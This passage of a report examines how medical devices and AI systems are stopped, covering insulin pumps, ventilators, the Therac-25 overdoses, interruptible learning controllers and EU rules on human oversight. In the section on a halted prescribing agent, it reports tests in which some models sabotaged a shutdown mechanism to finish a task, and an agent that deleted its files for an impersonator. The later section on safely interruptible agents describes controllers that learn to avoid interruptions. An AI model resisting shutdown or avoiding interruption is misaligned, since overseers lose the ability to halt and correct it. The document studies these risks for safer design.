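That rate depends on the drug. Suppose a person with type 1 diabetes normally gets 1 unit of background insulin an hour, but the software has raised this to 4 units an hour after a large dinner. Then the glucose sensor fails and she falls asleep. If the pump keeps the last rate for three hours, she gets 12 units instead of the 3 she would get at her normal background rate. The extra 9 units could easily cause severe hypoglycaemia, so the pump should go back to the background rate. For the patient on noradrenaline, keeping the last rate is usually safer, because a sudden drop to a low preset rate could make his blood pressure collapse.

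Suspending an insulin pump is safe only for a short time. Pumps use rapid-acting insulin, so the user has no long-acting insulin in her body. If she forgets to restart the pump, she could develop ketoacidosis within hours. A suspended pump therefore needs a reminder or a time limit, even when suspending it was the right response to low glucose.

Ventilators can turn off automatic control in stages. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a review, distinguishes between controlling a machine variable, such as the percentage of oxygen in the gas, and controlling a patient variable, such as the oxygen in the blood. If the sensor slips off the patient's finger, the ventilator can stop adjusting to blood oxygen but keep supplying the percentage of oxygen that the clinician set.

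A different backup protects patients who breathe partly by themselves. Many ventilators can let the patient start each breath and then assist it. If the patient takes no breath for a set time, often about 20 seconds, the ventilator switches to a backup mode and delivers breaths at a fixed rate. If the machine fails, a valve opens so that the patient can breathe room air, but this does not help a patient whom the anaesthetist has paralysed. Staff therefore keep a bag nearby that they can squeeze to inflate the patient's lungs.

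Devices that take commands over a network also need a fallback for a lost connection. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a design in which a central computer sends each bedside device a list of commands for the next several rounds. If a new list doesn't arrive, the device works through the old one and then enters a fail-safe mode. With five commands of ten seconds each, a pump could continue treatment through a 50-second interruption. It would be acting on old information during that time, which is acceptable for most infusions but not for a moving surgical instrument.

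### The same magnet, two different stops

A magnet on the chest affects many pacemakers differently from many implantable defibrillators. A pacemaker normally senses the heart's own beats and paces only when one is missing. Under a magnet, many pacemakers stop sensing and pace at a fixed rate. Surgeons use this when they cut with electric current near the device, because the pacemaker could otherwise register electrical noise as heartbeats and stop pacing.

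The same magnet makes many defibrillators suspend shocks without changing how they pace. This is what the staff wanted for the man with 25 inappropriate shocks. But some patients also depend on their defibrillator for pacing. During surgery, a magnet on such a patient's device prevents false shocks, but electrical noise could still stop the pacing and leave the patient without a heartbeat. To prevent that, someone has to reprogram the device before the operation.

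A clinician who sees only a lump under the skin may not know which device is implanted. Some manufacturers also let doctors switch off the device's response to a magnet. A stop mechanism that anyone can use in seconds is valuable in an emergency, but staff need to know what it will do in that patient and should watch the patient's pulse after applying it.

### How an easy resume key defeated a pause

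The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

The machine could stop itself in two ways. After a treatment suspend, the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a treatment pause, she could continue by pressing a single key, P for proceed. She could do this up to five times before the machine required a reset.

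In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine paused a few seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine paused again. After the fifth pause, it suspended treatment. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A normal dose was about 200.

In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain. The display indicated that the patient had received much less than the prescribed dose, though he had already received a massive overdose. He felt something like an electric shock and tried to get up, but the operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed P, and the machine fired again; the patient died five months later.

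The stop mechanism worked in the sense that the machine's sensors detected something wrong and the machine paused. It still failed, because the operator did not know what the message meant and could resume without finding out. She also had good reason to think the pause was harmless, since these machines paused often. Leveson and Turner report that one clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

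Almost any automatic stop can lead people to resume without checking if real faults are rare. Suppose a surgical robot has a serious fault in 1 of every 1,000 operations. Its monitor catches 95% of these faults but also stops the robot unnecessarily in 2% of the other operations. In 1,000 operations, the robot will stop about 21 times, only about once for a real fault. A surgeon who resumes without checking will be right about 20 times out of 21, which will make her more likely to do it again.

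It is better to match the effort of restarting to the fault than to make every restart difficult, because long interruptions also harm patients. After the accidents, AECL planned to make every dose-related interruption a full suspension, after which the operator would have to re-enter all the treatment settings. AECL also added hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. The older Therac-20 had such independent protective circuits, but AECL had left them out of the Therac-25.

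### Temporary intervention

Sometimes a clinician wants to interrupt a device briefly without shutting it down. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should provide a way to do this that is separate from an emergency stop. He uses "intervenability" to mean users' ability to change an automated system's behaviour temporarily or in a single case, after which the system returns to normal.

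Herrmann's main example is the automatic braking system in trucks. It sometimes brakes unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the system for a set time, then turn it back on and tell the driver. He adds that people often let a system carry on when they should intervene, because restarting after an emergency stop is slow and costly.

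Herrmann orders interventions in six levels by how much planning they require. On an insulin pump, they might look like this:

1. The user suspends delivery for half an hour.
2. She takes over and sets the doses herself for a while.
3. She temporarily raises the glucose target because she is exercising.
4. She tries a different target and watches what happens.
5. She sets a higher target in advance for tomorrow's long walk.
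6. She adjusts several devices that affect each other, such as the pump and a reminder system for other drugs.

The defibrillator magnet works much like a level 1 intervention, since most devices resume normal operation when someone removes the magnet. But a doctor who turns the shocks off with a programmer before surgery has to remember to turn them on again, and the patient has no protection if the doctor forgets.

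Automatic resumption, which Herrmann wants, seems right only for some devices, such as a defibrillator or an insulin pump, where the main danger is a patient left without treatment. A robot arm that restarted after 60 seconds could injure a patient if the surgeon's fingers were in the way. For such devices, the timer should only sound a reminder, and a person should do the restart.

Herrmann also distinguishes interventions from reconfiguration, which permanently changes the system. If users keep making the same intervention, someone should look for the cause and reconfigure the system. For example, a hospital whose nurses suspend the same pump every evening should find out why. On this view, 40 malfunctions in a day should have prompted an investigation of the Therac-25 before operators got used to pressing P.

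Herrmann's proposal is untested, which is its main weakness. He derived the six levels from psychological theory and says no complete intervention interface exists yet to study.

### Who may stop a device, and on what evidence

Perez argues that a kill switch is useless without rules for using it. For any stop, he asks what people can technically halt, who has the authority to halt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts.

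Even a simple stop button can go unused in an emergency. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one case, but it suggests that telling people they are allowed to stop a machine helps.

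Trained people hesitate too. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. Clinicians might well do the same during a long operation that seems nearly finished.

Anyone can stop an escalator, but under American law only qualified operators may perform an emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. California changed its refinery rules after a fire in 2012, so that any employee may recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge may order one. An operating theatre could let anyone present freeze the robot and cut its energy, because a short freeze is rarely dangerous, but let only the surgeon open the jaws or withdraw the arms. The nurse who first sees blood could then stop the robot without having to persuade anyone.

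Perez also collected about 1,400 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and analyzed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, people mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene in cases of informational, economic and social harm, and the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Two language models categorized the incidents, and people report incidents selectively, so the exact percentages don't mean much for hospitals.

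Someone may also stop a system without good reason. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It changed its mind after a rider was strangled on an escalator. London fines people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". That test depends on what the person had reason to believe at the time, and it would also suit a hospital. A nurse who stops a pump because its display shows ten times the prescribed dose acts reasonably even if the display is wrong.

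Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. He also criticizes the EU's AI Act for requiring a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems without specifying who may use it or on what evidence.

### Pressing the button

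The standard ISO 13850, which Perez quotes, requires a factory emergency stop to work with a single human action and override all other functions. A clinical device needs an exception when stopping it is more dangerous than letting it run. For example, a single touch should freeze a robot arm, but accidentally brushing against a ventilator shouldn't turn it off.

Designers can require confirmation for actions that lead to a more dangerous state. An instrument's cutting current can be stopped without confirmation, but restarting it requires confirmation. A ventilator needs confirmation to turn off but not to turn on, so the nurse might have to hold the off switch for three seconds and then confirm on the screen. Putting a guard around the button or placing a pedal away from the surgeon's feet also prevents accidental activation without slowing a deliberate stop much.

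Stopping a surgical robot partway through a movement can be more dangerous than letting it finish. A partly closed surgical clip can slip off an artery, so a robot that needs another 0.3 seconds to close it should probably finish before it stops. Such delays need strict limits, because the robot may be closing the clip on the wrong vessel. The manufacturer could set a maximum delay, show the surgeon that the robot has accepted her stop command, and provide a second control that stops the arm immediately.

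A device can often detect its own faults sooner than a person can, and it should then trigger the stop itself. It may also have to hand over control when it has no fault. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends that a system giving fluids alert the clinician to take over if the patient doesn't respond as expected, much as an autopilot alerts the pilot.

The hard part is doing this early enough. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally while a closed-loop pump keeps his blood pressure steady by giving more and more noradrenaline. The blood pressure alarm stays silent because the pressure is normal. When the pump reaches its maximum rate, the pressure falls quickly and the nurse takes over a patient in crisis. The FDA warns that automatic control can hide deterioration like this. It recommends that the device alert users when it nears its limits, for instance when it has delivered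 the maximum rate for longer than expected. In terms of the earlier formula, a warning at 70% of the maximum gives the nurse time to notice and understand the problem before *h* starts.

### Handing over and starting again

When a drug pump leaves automatic control, the FDA wants its display to show the clinician who takes over:

- how much of the drug the patient has received during automatic control
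- the history of his vital signs
- why the pump changed mode
- how the user can fix the problem

The first item matters most for drugs that act slowly. If an automatic system has just given a large dose that hasn't taken full effect, an anaesthetist who sees only that the patient is still lightly asleep may give another. The FDA therefore also suggests that manufacturers limit the total dose over time, including the part that hasn't yet taken effect.

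When the device restarts, it has no record of what the clinician did during the pause. If an anaesthetist gives 50 mg of propofol by hand and the software then resumes as though she had given none, it could exceed its own safety limit without detecting this. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter any treatment she gave before automatic control resumes. She may enter this wrongly in a busy theatre, so it would be safer for the device to read the dose from the syringe pump where it can, and to start with small adjustments.

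The FDA also recommends that devices log every mode change and every clinician intervention. Investigators can use the log to see why a stop happened, and hospitals can use it to identify unnecessary stops, which lead staff to ignore the necessary ones.

### An agent halted halfway through a prescription

Stopping software can leave a patient in danger too. Suppose an AI agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another. It has to cancel the old prescription, enter the new one, notify the pharmacy and book a blood test. If a doctor halts it after the first step, the patient has no blood thinner and may have a stroke. If the agent enters the new prescription first and the doctor halts it before it cancels the old one, the patient has two and may bleed.

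Neither order of the first two steps is safe, so the agent should prepare both changes as drafts and let the prescribing system apply them together, which database engineers call a transaction. The old prescription stays in place if the agent is halted before the transaction, and only the new one remains if it is halted afterward.

The message to the pharmacy can't be part of the transaction, because it can't be undone once a pharmacist has read it. The agent should send it last, and the system should have a cancellation message ready. If the pharmacist has already handed over the tablets, someone has to phone the patient. More generally, Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and somebody has to close each of them. He also cites a survey of agent security that reports that many agents in use have no way to roll back their actions.

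The most reliable way to halt an agent is to revoke its access to the prescribing system, because this works whatever the AI model produces. Instructing the model to stop is less reliable. Perez describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those tests were artificial, and a study of more realistic, benign scenarios found a much lower rate of resistance, about 16%. Even so, a hospital that can cut off access has no reason to depend on the model's cooperation.

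However, an agent without access to the prescribing system can't undo its own work. The hospital should therefore build the undo function into that system, so that a pharmacist or doctor can use it after the agent has stopped.

Agents can also obey too readily. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A magnet or a red button requires the person to be near the patient, which gives some protection. When a stop command arrives over a network, the system needs to verify who sent it quickly enough for an emergency.

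### A controller that learns from interruptions

Some software keeps learning while people use it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes how interrupting such software can teach it unintended behavior. In the paper's example, a robot gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside. These interruptions reduce its reward from working outdoors, so it learns to stay indoors even on dry days.

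A learning controller for anaesthesia could have the same problem. Suppose it can deepen a patient's sleep quickly or slowly. It gets a reward of 10 for the quick way if it finishes, and 7 for the slow way. But a cautious anaesthetist takes over in half of the quick cases, which reduces the reward in those cases to 2. The quick way therefore averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the controller learns to prefer the slow way.

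Whether this happens depends on how the controller learns. Many programs estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward *r* plus the value of what comes next. A method called Sarsa uses

*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is the action that actually follows, *Q* is the estimated value of taking that action there, and *γ* is a number that gives later rewards less weight. If the anaesthetist takes over, her action becomes *a*′ and lowers the estimate. Another method, Q-learning, uses

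*r* + *γ* max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*)

which is the value of the best action available next, whether or not the controller got to take it. In the example, it would keep valuing the quick way at 10.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the learner's way of choosing actions, so that the interruption doesn't count as part of the task. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning already meets this condition. Sarsa meets it only after a small change to its learning rule.

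The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which nobody could allow with real patients. A controller that ignores the anaesthetist's interruptions will also never learn from them that the quick way is dangerous for frail patients, even if that is why she took over. It would be better to record why she intervened and let the developers decide whether to change the controller, which is what Herrmann means by reconfiguration. This also avoids changing the device's behaviour during an operation.

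### A test plan for a stop mechanism

A manufacturer could test a stop mechanism in the following steps.

1. Define the safe states. For every function and every phase of treatment, write down what the device should do when it stops and how long the patient can tolerate it (*h*). A robot that is holding an artery needs a different entry from one with empty jaws.

2. Test on simulated patients. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes how engineers vary the settings of a computer model to create many synthetic patients and try the controller on each of them. The FDA also recommends connecting the real device to a simulated patient, which can expose faults in the hardware. The testers should stop the device at random moments and at the worst ones, and keep the simulation running long enough to see the harm. For a suspended insulin pump this means several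 hours.

3. Break the device. Disconnect the sensor, then make it report a normal value that never changes, which is harder to detect. Cut the power and the network, crash the main controller, and try some of these together. Check that the stop still works when the part it is supposed to stop has failed.

4. Test the people. Let clinicians use the device uneventfully for a long time, then cause a fault without warning, and measure *n*, *u* and *a*. The FDA recommends designing such tests to reveal complacency and automation bias. If the instructions rely on a user to prevent harm, it wants evidence that this is adequate. The slowest users matter more than the average. If the average takeover takes 60 seconds but 1 in 20 takes three minutes, a fallback mode that is safe for two minutes isn't good enough.

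5. Test false stops and restarts. Stop the device unnecessarily several times and then once for a serious reason, and see whether users press resume without checking. Give some of them an incomplete record of the drugs a colleague gave by hand, and check whether the device still restarts safely.

6. Halt software after every step. A task with six steps has seven places to stop, counting the start and the end. At each one, a pharmacist should check what the patient would actually receive. Also send a stop command from someone without authority, and check that the agent rejects it.

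7. Keep measuring in use. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review from 2026, recommends that evaluations include how often users override a system and how often it alerts them. A hospital should also follow up what happened to patients after each stop.

To be 95% confident that a stop fails less than 1% of the time, a manufacturer needs 299 consecutive tests without a failure. This is easy with simulated patients and feasible on a test bench, but few manufacturers could run 299 surprise drills with surgeons. They could run most of their drills in the few situations where *h* is shortest, and change the fallback mode wherever the surgeons are too slow.

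## What EU law requires when human intervention adds risk

Two EU laws apply to human intervention in medical AI. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), obliges manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. The AI Act obliges them to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. If a surgeon's intervention at a certain moment is more likely to injure the patient than to help, a manufacturer may seem unable to comply with both laws. COCIR relies on the MDR's duty to reduce risks when it argues for removing such interventions.

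The main official guidance on how the laws fit together is MDCG 2025-6, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of all the member states (MDCG, 2025). MDCG 2025-6 explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, to assess it. That includes every device in classes IIa, IIb and III, so it would include any robot that operates on a patient by itself. It doesn't include software that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's exemption for in-house devices.

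The MDCG gives neither law priority and describes their application as "simultaneous and complementary". Manufacturers can combine the paperwork but must comply fully with both laws, so they can't settle a conflict by choosing the one they prefer.

### The duty to reduce risks

Annex I of the MDR contains the general safety requirements. In its January 2020 version, reducing risks "as far as possible" means reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, a manufacturer could nearly eliminate the risk of an overdose from a drug pump by limiting the pump to tiny doses. The MDR doesn't require this, because the pump would then be useless to most patients.

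Manufacturers have to choose their measures in a fixed order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where appropriate, add protection, such as alarms, against risks that they can't eliminate.
3. Provide warnings and other safety information and, where appropriate, train the users.

Under this order, if pressing a stop button at one point in an operation would injure the patient, the manufacturer first has to look for a design in which pressing it at that point does no harm, before relying on a warning in the manual.

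Under the same order, a manufacturer that can design out an error at the first step shouldn't leave it in the robot and rely on the surgeon to catch it.

Annex I also has a specific duty on use error, meaning mistakes people make when using the device. The manufacturer must reduce as far as possible the risks from the device's ergonomics and the place where people use it, and must consider users' knowledge, experience, training and physical condition. This duty plainly covers one of the problems of human control that Cobbaert lists, an operator's poor knowledge of the device's state.

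It's less clear that the duty on use error supports COCIR's conclusion. Removing the surgeon's control is one way to prevent misuse, but a better display might prevent the same mistakes. Annex I doesn't mention removing users. A manufacturer would have to remove the control only if no better design made it safe and removing it helped the patient more than it harmed him. The second condition is the benefit-risk limit, which protects useful interventions as well as useful devices.

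The answer can change after the device goes on sale. Annex I makes risk management a continuous process, and manufacturers have to revise their measures if experience shows that the risks differ from what they expected. Annex III requires them to set indicators and threshold values for this reassessment. A surgical robot's manufacturer could record how often surgeons press stop during each step and what happens to those patients. If most presses during one step proved harmful, the manufacturer would have to reconsider the stop button.

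### The duty to allow oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The Commission marks passages that the latest amendments changed, and it has marked none in Article 14.

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements. So the Act, like the MDR, treats human oversight partly as a protection against risks that other measures haven't removed.

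Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The manufacturer can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, it might program a robot to wait for approval before cutting, and tell hospitals to have a second surgeon check the plan.

Under the fourth paragraph, the people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or "a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a "safe state".

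All of these abilities are subject to the words "as appropriate and proportionate". The requirement of effective oversight in the first paragraph isn't.

### A heart valve that is half open

Suppose a robot implants artificial heart valves through a catheter, a thin tube that a surgeon has passed into the heart from an artery in the leg. The new valve sits folded around a balloon. The robot positions the valve, then inflates the balloon for five seconds to press it into place. While inflated, the balloon blocks the blood leaving the heart. If the robot freezes halfway through the inflation, the blood stays blocked, but if it deflates the balloon at that point, the valve may come loose and drift away.

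In this example with invented numbers, the robot begins to inflate the balloon with the valve badly placed in 20 of 10,000 operations. All 20 patients suffer serious harm if the robot continues. The surgeon notices 10 of the bad placements, but she also wrongly believes the valve is badly placed in 1% of the other operations, or about 100. When the robot is halted halfway, half of the patients suffer serious harm.

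| What the surgeon can do | Patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Halt the robot immediately during inflation | 65 |
| Cancel before inflation, but not interrupt it | 10 |

With an immediate stop, the 10 bad placements she misses still harm 10 patients. Halting the other 10 bad placements harms 5 patients, and the 100 unnecessary halts harm about 50. The stop button therefore more than triples the number of serious injuries, and the operation has no additional benefit that offsets the added injuries.

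Under the MDR, the manufacturer ought to remove an immediate stop during inflation, but this conflicts with a literal reading of the AI Act's requirement for a stop button.

The last row of the table shows why the conflict may disappear. If the surgeon has to approve the valve's position before inflation begins, her good judgements prevent 10 injuries, while her bad ones only delay the procedure, since the robot can reposition the valve. She is no better at recognising bad placements than before, and the manufacturer has only moved her intervention to a moment when it's harmless.

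### Whether the laws really conflict

The two laws can be reconciled mainly because Article 14 describes a stop button that brings the system to a halt in a "safe state". A patient whose heart can't pump blood past a half-inflated balloon isn't in a safe state, so a button that freezes the robot at that moment doesn't fit that description. A button that makes the robot finish the last few seconds, deflate the balloon and then halt fits better, because it lets the surgeon stop the robot at the nearest safe point.

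The phrase "a similar procedure" gives the manufacturer more freedom in choosing the form of the control. Either the approval step before inflation or a command that withdraws the catheter before the balloon opens could qualify. The manufacturer would also have to tell surgeons that a stop command given during inflation takes effect with a delay, because the MDR requires manufacturers to inform users of any residual risks.

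The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" then allows the surgeon's powers to vary during the operation. She might have full control while the robot moves the catheter, be able to cancel before inflation, and have only a delayed stop during inflation. Article 14's stated purpose of minimising risks to health supports this reading, because an oversight feature that mainly injures patients doesn't serve that purpose.

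The EU's older Machinery Directive, from 2006, makes the exception more explicit. It requires an emergency stop on most machines, but not where one wouldn't lessen the risk. The AI Act has no equivalent sentence, so a manufacturer has to reach the same result by interpretation. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" in front of the whole list seem to support that interpretation. Given those words, the lack of a separate exception doesn't seem to show that lawmakers wanted none.

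The wording also helps with devices that only produce information. In Cobbaert's example of software that reads PCR curves, stopping the analysis is harmless, but a biologist might replace a correct reading with a wrong one. A manufacturer could prevent her from editing readings but let her reject one and repeat the test. Article 14 requires that she be able to decide not to use the system's output, and this design would allow that without letting her substitute her own reading. Whether she must also be able to reverse a reading depends on what is "appropriate and proportionate" for that test.

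Some conflicts would remain. Suppose a surgical step lasts 20 minutes instead of five seconds, and halting is dangerous throughout. A surgeon who can only refuse the step at the beginning and inspect the result at the end has little influence over what happens in between. This would be hard to call effective oversight, and the first paragraph of Article 14 has no exception for proportionality. The manufacturer might have to divide the step into shorter ones with safe stopping points between them, or have the surgeon perform it.

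An implanted device that acts within seconds is easier to reconcile with that paragraph, because it is in use for years. If an implanted defibrillator used AI, the cardiologist's power to inspect its records, reprogram it or suspend it might amount to effective oversight throughout that period.

The two laws can also conflict because they protect different interests. The MDR weighs benefits against risks to health and safety, while Article 14 also protects fundamental rights. Suppose software that allocates intensive care beds wrongly gives low priority to people with a certain disability. Doctors who override it correct this discrimination but make slightly more mistakes with everyone else. If they cause more deaths than they prevent, the MDR's benefit-risk test counts against overriding the software, even though protecting the disabled patients' rights is a reason to do so. The term "safe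 state" doesn't help resolve this conflict, because the dispute isn't about when to halt the software.

The safe design rule partly solves this problem, since the manufacturer should first correct how the software treats disabled patients. That correction would largely remove the reason for a risky override. If the manufacturer can't make it, it probably shouldn't sell the software for this purpose.

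There is also a practical objection to reading Article 14 flexibly, because the manufacturer first judges what is appropriate and may prefer to omit oversight features to save money. A notified body has to check that judgement, but the figures in the risk analysis come mostly from the manufacturer. In the valve example, the result depends on how many bad placements the surgeon notices and how often she is wrong. Testing her with a poor X-ray display could make her look more dangerous than she is. The manufacturer should have to show that it tried a better display before concluding that she adds risk.

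### The MDCG guidance on surgery

Questions 18 and 19 of MDCG 2025-6 cover oversight. In answer to Question 18, on what oversight the laws require, the MDCG says that manufacturers should build in limits the system can't override, and that the system should respond to its human operator. Manufacturers should also allow human intervention in "critical decision-making processes".

In its answer to Question 19, the MDCG broadly accepts that existing risk management can include human oversight, such as a stop button. It treats oversight as a risk-reduction measure, subject to the MDR's order of priority for such measures. This supports judging a stop button by its effect on patients.

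The MDCG's version of that order is slightly muddled because it puts safe design and protection measures under the same heading. The law firm Hogan Lovells separates them in its summary, as the MDR does. The shared heading makes it unclear whether a stop button counts as safe design or as protection. Protection seems more accurate for a button that a person has to press after something has gone wrong, and in that case a manufacturer should add it only after trying to remove the problem through design.

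In its answer to question 19, the MDCG says that a healthcare professional may oversee a surgical robot, with an ability to override it that varies with the risk. But the software of a highly autonomous surgical system should not let people intervene in "critical parts" of an operation and thereby leave the patient at risk.

Grammatically, that sentence could mean that designers should block intervention in every critical part, because intervening there always endangers the patient. It could also mean that they should block only the interventions that would endanger the patient.

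These interpretations lead to different results when a robot is stitching an artery. This is surely a critical part of an operation, but a surgeon may be able to halt the robot safely between two stitches. She would keep the power to do so only under the narrow interpretation.

The narrow interpretation seems better. The MDCG's only stated reason for blocking an intervention is danger to the patient, and that reason doesn't apply to a safe pause. The MDCG also tells the manufacturer to consider the matter in its risk assessment, which would have little purpose if the law banned intervention in every critical part.

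An earlier draft from 16 May, which the German pharmaceutical association Pharma Deutschland published as *Entwurf eines Fragen und Antwortdokuments* (2025), contains the same sentence without the limit to highly autonomous systems. That wording could have applied to a robot that assists a surgeon who is otherwise in control, so the final version, which appeared a month later, is less favourable to removing the surgeon.

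But the MDCG doesn't define "highly autonomous" or "critical". On the six-level scale for surgical robots, high autonomy is Level 4, and none of the FDA-cleared robots listed by Lee and colleagues was above Level 3. The MDCG's advice is mostly about future robots if it had something like Level 4 in mind, but it could affect surgery today if it also meant robots that mill bone by themselves to an approved plan.

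The answers to questions 18 and 19 can also conflict, because together they recommend human intervention in critical decisions but advise against it in critical parts of an operation. In the valve example they are compatible, because the surgeon approves the position before the robot inflates the balloon. They are harder to reconcile if the robot has to make an important decision during the dangerous step, such as whether to press harder or abandon the attempt when it meets resistance. The manufacturer could ask the surgeon in advance what the robot should do in that case, but only if the manufacturer had foreseen the problem.

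If the surgeon can't intervene during a critical step, the robot needs its own way of detecting trouble. The software that does this may itself be a high-risk AI system. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes draft guidelines in which a "safety function" may include monitoring a situation that could lead to physical harm. Suppose that AI monitors the balloon's pressure and halts the robot when it predicts that the balloon will burst. A person would then have to be able to oversee that AI, and might need to override a false stop. The risks of allowing that override would have to be weighed against the risks of preventing it.

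This guidance doesn't bind courts. The MDCG notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations, and that its document doesn't represent the Commission's official position. The Commission's health directorate announced the document on 19 June 2025 (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). The European Commission's *Guidance*, which lists such documents, describes them as a common understanding of how to apply the MDR in practice. Notified bodies will probably take that understanding seriously, so a manufacturer that blocks a dangerous intervention has a respectable argument when it seeks certification, but a judge might not agree after a patient is injured.

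### Must someone oversee every use?

German manufacturers were worried about Article 14 before the MDCG published its answers, and in June 2024 their digital health association, the SVDGV, wrote to the federal economics ministry. *Exemplary application of the EU AI Act to medical device use cases* (SVDGV, 2024) includes examples from four companies, among them Siemens Healthineers and the symptom-checking company Ada Health. The board member who signed the letter was also a vice president at Ada Health, so the letter represents the views of companies that have to comply.

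The association asked whether a person has to oversee each use of an AI system. It gave the example of software that analyses medical images before a doctor can open the patient's file, and asked whether someone should oversee the analysis while it runs or whether it is enough for the doctor to review the results later.

Article 14 seems to require that people be able to oversee the system, not that they check every output. Its fifth paragraph supports this reading. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for certain police and border uses. Lawmakers therefore knew how to require a human check of each decision, but they did not require one for medical devices.

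If this is right, a device can operate with a human on the loop and still comply, and selective deferral might comply too. A hospital could let software clear low-risk mammograms by itself, as long as the people responsible could monitor its performance, withdraw individual patients from automatic clearance and halt the system. They would need enough information about the cleared cases, because a radiologist who never sees those scans or learns how the women fared can't oversee the software effectively.

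For the image analysis, reviewing the results later is probably enough if the doctor sees them before she treats the patient. It wouldn't be enough if the software also ranked the files by urgency, because a wrong ranking could delay treatment before anyone reviewed it.

The SVDGV also warned that interrupting some technical processes might have unintended results and create a risk of its own. It gave no example, so its letter is weak evidence that the problem is common. A hypothetical case is software that someone halts after it has analysed half of a brain scan. A doctor might mistake the partial result for a complete one and conclude that the other half is normal. The software could reach a safe state by discarding the result or clearly labelling it as incomplete. Like the valve robot, it still needs a stop function, designed to avoid the risk that interruption creates.

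The association's remaining problem, that some AI systems run as mobile apps with no interface for an expert, is harder to solve. Ada's app, for example, asks people about their symptoms and suggests possible causes and how soon to seek care. The user is usually a layperson at home. If she reports something like suicidal thoughts or chest pain that may indicate a heart attack, the app stops its questions and tells her to seek help immediately, but she can continue.

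It's unclear who oversees this app under Article 14. The article's list of abilities is for people assigned to oversight, and it refers to a "deployer", the person or organisation using the system. The patient with the phone may be the only person able to intervene in time, but the MDCG explains that somebody who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity isn't a deployer. She is still a "user" under the MDR, a term that includes laypeople, so the duty on use error protects her.

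The manufacturer could oversee the app as a whole, by monitoring errors and withdrawing a faulty version, while the patient can still ignore its advice. This resembles the human-in-command role and fits Ada's question about whether oversight concerns the system in general or each use. But it offers little help to a patient who has just been wrongly told to stay at home and may not know enough about medicine to recognise the mistake.

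### Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026

Most of this conflict is still in the future, because the MDR already applies to medical devices but Article 14 doesn't yet. In May 2026, the EU agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products with their own safety laws, including medical devices.

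Until then, a manufacturer that removes a dangerous stop button has to justify the removal mainly under the MDR. Designing for both laws now would still be sensible, since a surgical robot takes years to develop and may stay on sale well after 2028.

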